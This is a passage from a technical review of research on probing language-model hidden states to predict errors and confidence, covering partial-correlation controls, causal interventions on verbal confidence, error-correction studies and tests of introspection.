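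Fine-tuning changed the models, so these experiments show what a model can learn to predict, which may differ from what its original hidden states contain. They still suggest how to interpret the results on TruthfulQA, where probes trained on that dataset separate common misconceptions from true answers very well. If hidden states contained a general signal for confident mistakes, those probes should also have worked on other questions, but on their own they transferred poorly.

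## What hidden states add to output probabilities

A model computes its output probabilities from its final hidden state, and it tends to give right answers higher probabilities than wrong ones. A probe trained to predict correctness could therefore succeed just by estimating the model's output confidence, which is available from the probabilities without a probe. Most of the correctness probes described so far were either not compared with output confidence or only compared side by side. A side-by-side comparison shows which score predicts correctness better, but not how much the probe adds to output confidence.

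### Early disagreements between probes and outputs

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, studied why probes often answered questions more accurately than the models themselves. They used two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and three sets of questions: yes-or-no questions from web searches (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ) and factual claims (CREAK). They compared the answer the model gave the higher probability with the answer preferred by a linear probe on the final layer. The accuracies were:

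| Model and method | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, output | 61.8% | 76.1% | 51.1% |
| GPT-2 XL, probe | 62.9% | 78.8% | 63.5% |
| GPT-J, output | 61.8% | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| GPT-J, probe | 62.5% | 88.6% | 71.0% |

Some researchers had described such gaps as models "lying". Liu and colleagues found few cases in which the output was confidently wrong and the probe confidently right, except on CREAK, where the probes also made many errors. In most disagreements, either the output or the probe had low confidence. Much better calibration explained a large part of the probes' advantage.

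The probes had also trained on labelled examples, while the models answered without any. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on true question-and-answer pairs, its outputs beat the original model's probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but did 1.7 points worse on BoolQ. So part of the original gap came from the labels, not from knowledge missing from the outputs.

In four of the six cases, a weighted average of the probe's and the model's probabilities was more accurate than the probe alone. For GPT-J on SciQ, the weighted average was 90.5% accurate. Each score contained information the other lacked, even where one was clearly more accurate.

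### Partial correlation

Partial correlation is one way to measure what a probe adds. It is the correlation that remains between two quantities after removing what a third predicts about each. Suppose a probe gives higher scores to tokens that the model predicts badly, but the model is also less confident about those tokens. Partial correlation shows, roughly, whether higher scores still go with worse predictions among tokens with the same confidence.

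With one control, the formula is:

```
partial = (r(probe, loss) − r(probe, doubt) × r(loss, doubt))
          / √((1 − r(probe, doubt)²) × (1 − r(loss, doubt)²))
```

Here r is an ordinary correlation, and doubt is 1 minus the model's highest probability. If the probe has a correlation of 0.50 with the loss and 0.60 with doubt, and doubt has a correlation of 0.70 with the loss, the partial correlation is only 0.14. It would be zero if the probe's correlation with the loss were 0.42.

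Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, used this method to study how well hidden states predict a model's loss on each token. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on Wikipedia text and record the loss, the highest probability, the hidden state at one layer and the length of that state for every token.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts the loss from the highest probability and the length.
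3. Label each token according to whether its loss was above or below this prediction.
4. Train a linear probe on the hidden states to predict the label.
5. On new text, calculate the partial correlation between the probe's score and the loss, using ranks instead of raw values and controlling for the highest probability and the length.

After these controls, the probe mainly has to predict whether the model's most probable token is wrong and, if so, how large the loss is. If that token has a probability of 0.6, the loss is 0.51 when it is correct and at least 0.92 when it is wrong.

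These are the correlations for three models:

| Controls | GPT-2 Small | Qwen 2.5 7B | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.514 | 0.650 | 0.175 |
| Length | 0.514 | 0.646 | 0.212 |
| Highest probability | 0.289 | 0.236 | 0.092 |
| Highest probability and length | 0.289 | 0.240 | 0.107 |
| Both of these and entropy | 0.211 | 0.103 | 0.035 |

Across 14 models, controlling for the highest probability and length reduced the correlation by an average of 60.3% (range 43.8% to 75.8%). These percentages are shares of the correlation, not of the information in the hidden state. The probes were trained on labels from which confidence had already been partly subtracted, so an ordinary correctness probe might lose a different share.

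Controlling for entropy matters because the highest probability omits much of the information in the output. Suppose two predictions both give their first choice a probability of 0.5. If the other half goes to a single token, the entropy is 1 bit, but if it is spread evenly over 1,000 tokens, the entropy is about 6 bits and the average loss will be much higher. A probe that detects only this difference adds nothing to the full list of probabilities. The 60.3% figure doesn't control for entropy, and in the Qwen model that control removed more than half of what was left.

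If a model's probabilities matched the actual frequencies for every hidden state, its average loss would equal its entropy, and no probe could predict the average loss better than entropy does. The correlation remains after all three controls, which suggests that the model's probabilities are wrong in ways that its hidden states partly predict.

### What the controls show about length

Carmichael also reports a partial correlation of −0.002 between length alone and the loss in GPT-2 Small. According to the paper, though, the controls in that comparison include length itself, so the result would be close to zero whatever information length carried.

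Comparing the controls is more informative. The linear effect of length had already been subtracted from the probe's training labels, so its score should have little to do with length. If length had a correlation of 0.3 with the loss, then by the formula, controlling for length would have raised the GPT-2 correlation from 0.514 to about 0.54. It stayed at 0.514, so length was probably almost unrelated to the loss, which is consistent with the near-chance accuracy of probes that read only length. In Pythia-410M, however, controlling for length raised the correlation from 0.175 to 0.212, so length was related to either the loss or the probe's score. We can't tell which from these figures.

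### A control from the final layer

A probe in the middle of the network might only detect information that the final layer also contains. To test this, Carmichael trained a small neural network to predict the loss from the final layer's state and added its predictions to the controls. At layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, where the probe did best, the partial correlation fell from 0.288 to 0.140. Carmichael interprets the remainder as information that this final-layer predictor doesn't recover.

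This result does not show that the final layer lacks the information. The neural network had learned to predict the whole loss, much of which depends on confidence, while the probe had learned to predict only the part that confidence does not explain. When Carmichael trained an ordinary linear probe to predict that part at layer 11, the last of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers (the paper numbers them from zero), it scored 0.282, nearly as high as at layer 8.

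A simple readout could therefore recover about as much signal at the end of the network as in the middle, although the two layers might carry different parts of it. Training the final-layer predictor on the same labels as the probe would make the test fairer. The paper defines the layer-11 state as the residual stream before the final normalisation, so training the same probe on the normalised state would show whether normalisation removes any of the signal.

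### Pythia models that lose the signal

The signal is stronger in some models than in others. Carmichael measured nine Pythia models trained in much the same way. In six of them, the partial correlation was between 0.21 and 0.38. In the other three, which all have 24 layers and 16 attention heads, it was about 0.10. Carmichael treats anything up to 0.15 as too weak to count, because random and undertrained probes can score near that level.

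Earlier checkpoints show how this developed in two models with hidden states of the same size:

| Training step | Pythia-1B | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.315 | 0.297 |
| 1,000 | 0.303 | 0.314 |
| 16,000 | 0.134 | 0.123 |
| 64,000 | 0.257 | 0.214 |
| 128,000 | 0.206 | 0.125 |
| 143,000 | 0.246 | 0.106 |

Both models kept improving at predicting text, and the 1.4B model finished with the lower perplexity (18.4 against 20.6). Carmichael concludes that training erased the signal in the larger model. Both models use the same kind of normalisation, so normalisation alone can't explain the difference.

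The measure would fall to zero if the information were "erased", but also if the model learned to use it in its predictions, because the output would then already reflect it. At step 256 the models had perplexities above 1,400, so their probabilities must have contained large, systematic errors that a probe could learn. Losing that signal would be an improvement. The final-layer control can't separate the two explanations, since it also removes anything that the final layer makes available.

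A probe can also fail to find a signal that is present. Most of the probes Carmichael trained on C4, a collection of web text, failed, and the one for Qwen 2.5 7B scored −0.029. Yet the probe trained on Wikipedia scored 0.191 on C4 text in the same model. For the Pythia models that lost the signal, however, Carmichael also tried nonlinear probes, and the best scored only 0.17, so a slightly more flexible readout isn't enough to recover it.

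The role of architecture is also uncertain. Within the Pythia models, the effect of having 24 layers can't be separated from that of having 16 heads. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers and heads and the same hidden-state size, but Mistral scores 0.313 and Llama 0.093. Training must therefore matter as well, despite the paper's title.

### How useful the extra signal is

Carmichael tested whether the probe catches errors that output confidence misses by flagging the 20% of tokens that each rated worst, counting any token with above-median loss as an error. In GPT-2 Small, 14.9% of errors were flagged by the probe but not by confidence. Flagging 20% of tokens at random would have caught 13.0% that confidence missed. If confidence catches 35% of the errors, for example, a random 20% of tokens will include a fifth of the remaining 65%.

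On three question-answering tasks, the probe alone flagged between 10.9% and 13.4% of the wrong answers in seven of nine combinations of model and task. The paper summarises this as about one in eight wrong answers. It gives no random baseline for these tasks, but the figures are close to the 13.0% that random flagging would give on ordinary text. For confident false answers on TruthfulQA, the probe's AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.57, so it hardly detected them.

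These results come from a single-author preprint and need independent replication. The main ones concern per-token loss on Wikipedia text, which does not measure whether an answer is true.

### A stronger baseline for whole answers

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) tested what hidden states add to output probabilities for detecting wrong answers. The tests used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two cybersecurity tasks. One task was multiple choice. The other asked for the catalogue identifier of an attack technique or software weakness, and a response counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist.

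Their baseline combined five kinds of information: the answer itself, its format, its text, the prompt, and signals from generation such as token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers. They trained a classifier on each kind and another to combine the five scores. They then added a sixth score, from a linear probe on a hidden state about 70% of the way through the network. These are the AUROCs, with the model's full response included in the multiple-choice baseline:

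| Task and model | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Baseline and hidden states | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, Qwen | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Open-ended, Llama | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple-choice, Qwen | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Multiple-choice, Llama | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

The probe's results looked strongest on the open-ended task, but it added the least to the baseline there. The identifiers alone gave an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen, which left little room for improvement. The same identifiers could occur in the training and test data, so a classifier could learn which ones were invented. Extracting new hidden states from a separate statement about each identifier raised the probe's own AUROC for Qwen to 0.978, but the gain from adding it to the baseline rose only to 0.004.

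The difference between the two tasks largely disappears when the gains are measured as a share of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. Hidden states closed a modest 14% to 17% of that gap in all four rows.

The gain also depended on how much of the output the baseline covered. Llama often explained its choice, and hidden states added 0.060 when the baseline had only the text of the selected option but 0.039 when it had the full response. About a third of the 0.060 was therefore available from the response text. Removing the probabilities and other generation signals from the baseline also increased the gain, although the combined detector got worse.

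Li and colleagues found that hidden states still added some signal to a much fuller description of the output than Carmichael's controls provide. They measured only discrimination, so their results don't show whether this signal would also improve calibration.

### Knowledge of self and knowledge of text

A signal in the hidden states that adds to the output probabilities isn't necessarily about the model itself. The model also processes its own answer as text, so its hidden states may reflect that a claim is implausible or contradicts the prompt. Another model reading the same answer could detect this just as well.

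Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, tried to detect unsupported claims in retrieval-augmented generation, where a model answers from documents supplied with the question. The responses came from six models, including GPT-4 and several Llama 2 models. A separate "observer" model read the documents, the question and the finished response. To detect responses containing claims that the documents didn't support, a linear probe used the observer's hidden states from a middle layer, averaged over the tokens of the response.

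The researchers trained a probe for each of four observers on 15,090 human-annotated responses. On 2,700 new responses, the probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.879 to 0.894. These scores were partly due to pooling responses from models that make unsupported claims at very different rates. When AUROC was calculated separately for each of the six models, the best observer averaged 0.857. Leaving one of the six models out of training changed the results by no more than about 0.02 on average, so the probe didn't depend on having seen a particular model's style.

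Rathmayr and colleagues also prompted each observer to judge whether the response contained unsupported claims. The probability of "Yes" gave an AUROC of only 0.418 to 0.728. They tried only one prompt, and the probe was trained on thousands of labels, so better prompting might narrow the gap. Still, the observers' hidden states predicted the label much better than their answers did, even though other models had written the text. A gap between a probe's predictions and a model's answers is therefore not evidence of self-knowledge.

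The task suits a model that didn't write the response, because everything needed to judge the response is in the text. When a model answers from memory, its own states might contain information that another model's wouldn't, such as how weakly it has stored a fact. Rathmayr and colleagues didn't train probes on the states of the models that wrote the responses, so their study can't show whether those states contain anything extra.

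To separate the two kinds of knowledge, researchers could take two models of similar ability, A and B, and let each read both models' answers to the same questions. They would then train a separate probe for each combination of reader and writer, using the same amount of data. Self-knowledge would produce a pattern like this one, with invented AUROCs:

| States from | A's answers | B's answers |
|---|---|---|
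| Model A | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Model B | 0.80 | 0.83 |

Each model's states predict its own errors better than the other model's states do, so the difference isn't explained by one model being the better reader overall. The comparison needs no special record of how the answer was written, because a transformer's hidden state at a token depends only on its weights and the tokens so far. A model that rereads its answer after the same prompt has the same states as when it wrote it, apart from rounding, and another model given the same text lacks only the writer's weights.

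The advantage would also have to remain after controlling for output confidence, because a model's probabilities for its own answer are specific to that model too. The baseline should therefore include the writer's output probabilities and the other model's hidden states, and the test should measure how much the writer's hidden states add to that baseline. Kadavath and colleagues used part of this design when they compared two models, but they had fine-tuned both for the task.

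## Whether models use these signals when they state their confidence

A successful probe shows that a signal is readable, but not that the model uses it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the hidden state and see what happens to the output.

### What interventions can show

Researchers have four main ways to test whether a hidden state affects the confidence a model states:

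- Steering adds a direction to the state. If the stated confidence changes, later layers respond to that direction, though a large addition can have effects that the model's own signal never has.
- Patching restores the original state at one token and layer after the researchers have damaged the input, as in Teplica and colleagues' causal tracing. If the model's usual response returns, that state holds enough information to produce it.
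- Noising replaces the state with an average over many prompts. If the response changes, the model needed something specific in that state. If it doesn't, the model may simply hold a copy elsewhere.
- Attention blocking prevents one token from reading another, which shows the route that information takes.

Each test also needs a comparison with a token that should make no difference, because any large change to a hidden state might disturb the output.

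### Where stated confidence comes from

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) used all four on Gemma 3 27B and repeated most of the experiments on Qwen 2.5 7B. Their main prompt contained a trivia question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, and instructions to choose one of ten ratings from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It ended with the word "Confidence" and a colon, after which the model gave its rating.

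The model might compute its confidence at the final colon, when it has to give the rating, or it might evaluate the answer as soon as the answer ends and retrieve the result later. The line break after the answer can distinguish these explanations. It comes before the instructions, and the state there depends only on the text so far, so it can't reflect the request for a rating. However, the prompt began by telling the model that it would see an answer it had given before, which may have suggested some kind of review.

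Kumaran and colleagues made a steering direction by subtracting the average state for 25 answers with the lowest ratings from the average for 25 with the highest. All 50 answers were correct, so the direction doesn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding it at the line break raised the model's stated confidence, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The effect was strongest at layers 21–25 of the model's 62. Steering at the colon also worked, but mainly at layers 30–35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

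Patching gave the same order. The researchers replaced the answer's input vectors with averages, and the stated confidence fell to the lowest rating. Restoring the original state at the line break recovered part of the confidence and worked best at layer 25. Restoring the state at the colon recovered nearly all of it, but only after layer 30. Noising either token partly disrupted the ratings.

The state at the line break might contain a copy of the answer rather than an evaluation of it. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by replacing it with the line-break state from a different question. States from low-confidence questions lowered the rating and states from high-confidence questions raised it, in both cases by more than swaps between questions with similar ratings did. They conclude that the line break carries confidence rather than features of the answer that correlate with it. The swap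 doesn't fully establish this, because it would have the same result if the state recorded that a name was obscure and later layers gave obscure names lower ratings.

To trace the route, they used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, and blocked attention across 12 layers at a time. These are the approximate shares of ratings that changed:

| Blocked route | Ratings changed |
|---|---|
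| Colon reading the question and answer | 10% |
| Colon reading the token after the line break (control) | 10% |
| Colon reading the line break | 21% |
| Line break reading the answer | 20% |

The last two effects peaked at layers 30–36 and 22–28, so information seems to move from the answer to the line break and then to the colon. But it can also take other routes. With the longer prompt, preventing the colon from reading the line break had no effect. Preventing all later tokens from reading the answer's last token changed 50% of ratings, compared with 20% when the line break could still read that token.

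For the longer prompt, the blocking results don't rule out a calculation made on request, although Kumaran and colleagues take them to. More than a hundred tokens of instructions lie between the line break and the colon, and the model can also attend to the answer at those positions, so some of the evaluation might happen there. The steering and swap results better support the narrower claim that the model has a usable signal before the request.

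### How much token probabilities explain

Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence was only weakly related to how probable the answer's tokens were. The tokens' average log-probability explained only 8.4% of the variance in the confidence ratings, a correlation of 0.29, and 4.9% when the model gave its rating in the same run as the answer. The ratings weren't just noise, since those from the two runs had a correlation of 0.63. Probes on the state at the line break explained substantially more of the variance than the log-probabilities alone.

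However, an average log-probability omits how the remaining probability was spread over other tokens, and that spread mattered in Carmichael's comparisons. The result therefore shows that stated confidence reflects more than the average log-probability of the chosen tokens, but not that it is independent of the full output distribution.

The average log-probability separated right answers from wrong ones better than the stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.71, so drawing confidence from a different source doesn't necessarily make it more accurate.

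### Detecting and correcting errors

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the state at the line break also affects what a model does about its mistakes. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions and rated its confidence. It then saw each answer again, said whether it was correct, and gave a final answer. It accepted 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Accuracy rose from 75.5% for the first answers to 79.2% for the final ones.

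The model chose each original answer because its tokens were the most probable at each step. The researchers argue that if confidence came only from that choice, the model would have no basis for rejecting the answer afterwards, so they looked for a partly separate evaluation. Among wrong answers, token probabilities barely predicted which ones the model would reject, with an AUROC close to 0.5. Stated confidence reached about 0.7, and a probe on the line break at layer 30 reached 0.958.

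The probe's high score measures its agreement with the model's verdict, which was often wrong. Across all questions, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.91 with how strongly the model favoured "yes" over "no", but only 0.46 with whether the answer was right. The probe can therefore read something close to the verdict before the model is asked to check its answer, even when the verdict is wrong.

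Kumaran and colleagues also tried to predict which corrections would succeed. Among 856 wrong answers that the model changed, stated confidence and the other outputs predicted success no better than chance. A probe on the line break had an AUROC of 0.614, so the line break contained a little information about whether the model could find the right answer. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the corresponding probe reached 0.679.

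Whether a model corrects an answer successfully could depend just on how easy the question is. The researchers controlled for the share of 20 sampled answers that were right, and the probe still added information about whether the final answer was correct, raising AUROC from 0.915 to 0.934. But the other predictors had failed on the difficult group of 856, so a baseline of 0.915 suggests that this test included many answers from outside that group.

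### Sufficient but not necessary

The same study tested the line break's causal role on 1,000 questions. Its measure, d′, is zero when the model accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and rises as it distinguishes them better. The researchers again replaced the answer's input vectors with averages, then restored one original state at a time:

| State restored | Layer with the best result | d′ |
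|---|---|---|
| None, with the answer intact | | 1.17 |
| None, with the answer replaced | | 0.09 |
| Last token of the answer | 15 | 1.23 |
| Line break | 30 | 0.89 |
| Last token of the prompt | 35 | 1.25 |

Restoring the line break recovered about 74% of the lost ability. Restoring the following token recovered none of it at any layer, although a probe could predict the model's verdict from either token.

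Noising the line break alone changed d′ by at most 0.06, so that state wasn't necessary when the rest of the prompt was intact. At layer 27, noising the answer's last token reduced d′ to 0.82, and noising both reduced it to 0.31. The two tokens therefore seem to carry overlapping information, so testing the line break alone would have missed its role.

Patching the hidden state at the line break can't show whether that state contains an evaluation of the answer or just a copy of it. If attention had copied the answer there, restoring the state would still let the model check the answer at later tokens. The swap experiment on stated confidence makes a pure copy less likely, but it used a different task.

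### Signals that stated confidence misses

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, report a readable signal that seems to have little connection with what models say. They built arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong one. They tested four Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and ran one of them both with and without step-by-step thinking.

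Linear probes detected the altered contexts with an AUROC above 0.98 in every case. The four models never hedged in their ordinary answers, and the thinking version hedged less than 2% of the time. When the models were asked for a confidence score, their scores clustered at the two ends of the scale. Goel and colleagues report that answers at both ends were wrong about equally often, but don't give the error rates.

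"Knowing" may be too strong a word for what the probes detected. When the researchers averaged the vectors of all the tokens, a probe reached about 0.91 at layer 0, which contains only the token embeddings, before the model has done any computation. Much of the difference must therefore be available from the numbers and units in the text. Probes at later layers did better, and they recognised kinds of error missing from their training data with an AUROC of at least 0.916. This may mean they learned a more general sign of inconsistency, although the baseline from the text alone is high.

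The same probes failed to predict whether the altered step would cause a wrong final answer, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53. This shows that detecting an altered context and predicting its consequences are different tasks. Goel and colleagues trained these probes only to detect the alteration, so the hidden states may still contain information about the consequences.

The paper's definition of failure makes the result harder to interpret. A problem counts as a failure only if the model answered it correctly with the original context and wrongly with the altered one. According to the paper's formula, the comparison group includes problems that the model got wrong in both cases. Accuracy with the original context was at most 31%, so most of the comparison group also ended with wrong answers. A probe that predicted wrong answers perfectly could therefore do poorly on this measure.

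These results are compatible with Kumaran and colleagues' findings about trivia, because a model may use an evaluation of its own short answer and still ignore a wrong intermediate result that someone else has inserted. Goel and colleagues claim only that the signal is readable, and they leave patching to future work. Without patching experiments, we can't tell whether the models never use this signal or use it in ways that their confidence scores don't show.

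### Use without introspection

If changing a model's hidden state changes its report, the report depends on that state. This dependence isn't enough to show introspection as Singh and colleagues define it, which requires both information that the input alone can't supply and a representation about the model's own representations.

Singh and colleagues show how easily a test can miss the first requirement. In an earlier experiment, models had to predict a label that researchers had computed from the models' hidden states. The label described how strongly a model favoured a memorised fact over a contradictory one in the prompt. Singh and colleagues trained a classifier on the input embeddings of just two names, such as "France" and "Rome". It was more accurate than the models in all four comparisons, by between 1 and 9 percentage points. The models could therefore have predicted the label from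 the input alone.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined a test in which models report whether a researcher has injected a concept into their hidden states. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B seemed able to do this, with very few false alarms on ordinary prompts. But when the researchers added prompts that told the model to be obsessed with a concept, both models often reported these as injections too. Given a choice between an altered prompt, an injection and no intervention, the models failed to distinguish the two kinds of intervention. Their earlier success could have come from detecting that something was unusual.

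The error-detection study raises a similar issue. Gemma was better at rejecting another model's wrong answers than its own. With the same neutral wording, it accepted 59% of its own wrong answers but only 31% of plausible wrong answers from GPT-4o. A probe trained on Gemma's own answers also predicted its verdicts on another set of GPT-4o's wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.84. Gemma may be judging how well an answer fits a question, whoever wrote it. It uses that judgement when it states its confidence, but the judgement need not be about how the answer was produced.

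### Surprise and entropy

Models also have internal representations of quantities related to their output confidence. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, studied two of these quantities, mainly in Llama-3.1-70B. One is surprise, or how improbable the latest token was under the model's previous prediction. The other is the entropy of the model's next prediction. To find the representations, they grouped the hidden states at layer 21 by the value of each quantity and averaged each group. The averages lay along an orderly curve in each case, so both quantities were easy to read from the hidden states.

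Moving the states along the entropy curve changed the output's entropy only slightly, and much less than moving them along the surprise curve did. Moving them towards greater surprise made the predictions less confident. A representation can therefore track output entropy closely but have little influence on it, which a probe alone would not reveal.

Because of this connection, output confidence also depends on whether the model wrote the text it is reading, which has nothing to do with truth. After post-training, models predicted the next token more confidently when reading their own responses than when reading other models' responses to the same questions. In models with about 70 billion parameters, entropy was 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on their own responses (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). A model could therefore be more confident when continuing its own wrong answer than when continuing another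 model's correct answer.

Asvin G. and Lindsey then instructed Llama to answer a question and explicitly report whether someone else had supplied the beginning of its answer. They supplied a beginning on a topic the model might not have chosen. In five subject areas, the model gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. When they changed what later tokens could retrieve from the user's question so that it matched the supplied topic, the probability fell to 0.16 in one area and below 0.01 in the other four.

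The part of this change that lay in the entropy and surprise directions had no effect on the report, and the rest reproduced the full effect. A model's explicit reports and the confidence of its predictions can therefore depend on different signals. But in this experiment the model reported who wrote the text, not how confident it was, so models might still use surprise when they state their confidence.

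### What causal use implies about normalisation

Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 7B normalise the input to every sublayer, so the line-break experiments also test whether information survives normalisation. Information can move from the line break to a later token only through attention, which receives only a normalised copy of the state at the line break. If changing that state changes the model's rating, some of the difference must have survived normalisation. The steering, patching, noising and swap experiments on stated confidence all support this inference, as does patching in the error-detection study. Attention blocking confirms the route but doesn't identify the information that travels along it.

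Patching and swapping replace the whole state, including its length, so the experiments don't show that the signal was in the state's direction from the start. The next sublayer could turn a difference in length at layer 25 into a difference in direction, which attention could then use.

Steering gives better evidence about direction. Kumaran and colleagues scaled their vector to 3% of the state's length and multiplied it by 2 or 5. At the larger setting, adding a vector at right angles to the state turns the state by about 8.5 degrees but lengthens it by only 1.1%. Subtracting the vector lengthens the state by the same amount, yet adding and subtracting had opposite effects on the rating. The change in length can't explain these opposite effects, provided the vector was close to a right angle with the state. A direct test would swap only the length between confident and unconfident states,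 and then only the direction.

At the final colon, the model gives the rating whose first token has the highest logit. If the unembedding received the last hidden state at its original length, every logit would be multiplied by the same positive number, and the same token would still have the highest. Discarding length at the last step therefore changes the probabilities of the possible ratings but can't change which one the model states.

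Output entropy, by contrast, depends on the overall scale of the logits. Asvin G. and Lindsey steered the first 40 of Llama's 80 layers, and a vector added there can remain in the residual stream until the end. It could then change the entropy by altering the final normalisation's divisor, as entropy neurons do, without any later layer using it as a signal of surprise. Repeating the experiment with that divisor frozen would distinguish this effect from later layers using the signal. Their test of explicit reports avoids this problem because it changed what attention retrieves, which the model computes from normalised states. The result shows that information about the intended topic survives normalisation, but it isn't evidence about confidence.

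Singh and colleagues' experiments support a limited version of the inference. Where a model reliably reported injected concepts, some effect of the injection must have reached its output. The experiments provide little evidence about whether a naturally occurring confidence signal would also reach the output. In a pre-norm model, the detector of unusually long states that Singh and colleagues imagine would also need a reference component, or an earlier sublayer that had already turned the extra length into a change of direction.

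Probe results alone don't show that models use these signals when they state their confidence. Goel and colleagues' probes used the original hidden states and standardised each coordinate, which leaves differences in vector length between examples. Their success doesn't establish that a later layer could extract the same signal from a normalised copy of those states.

A lack of causal effect also does not show that normalisation removed the signal. At the token after the line break, a probe could read the verdict but patching had no effect, perhaps because later tokens attended little to that position. Training the same probe on the normalised copy at that position would show whether the signal was still available to later tokens.
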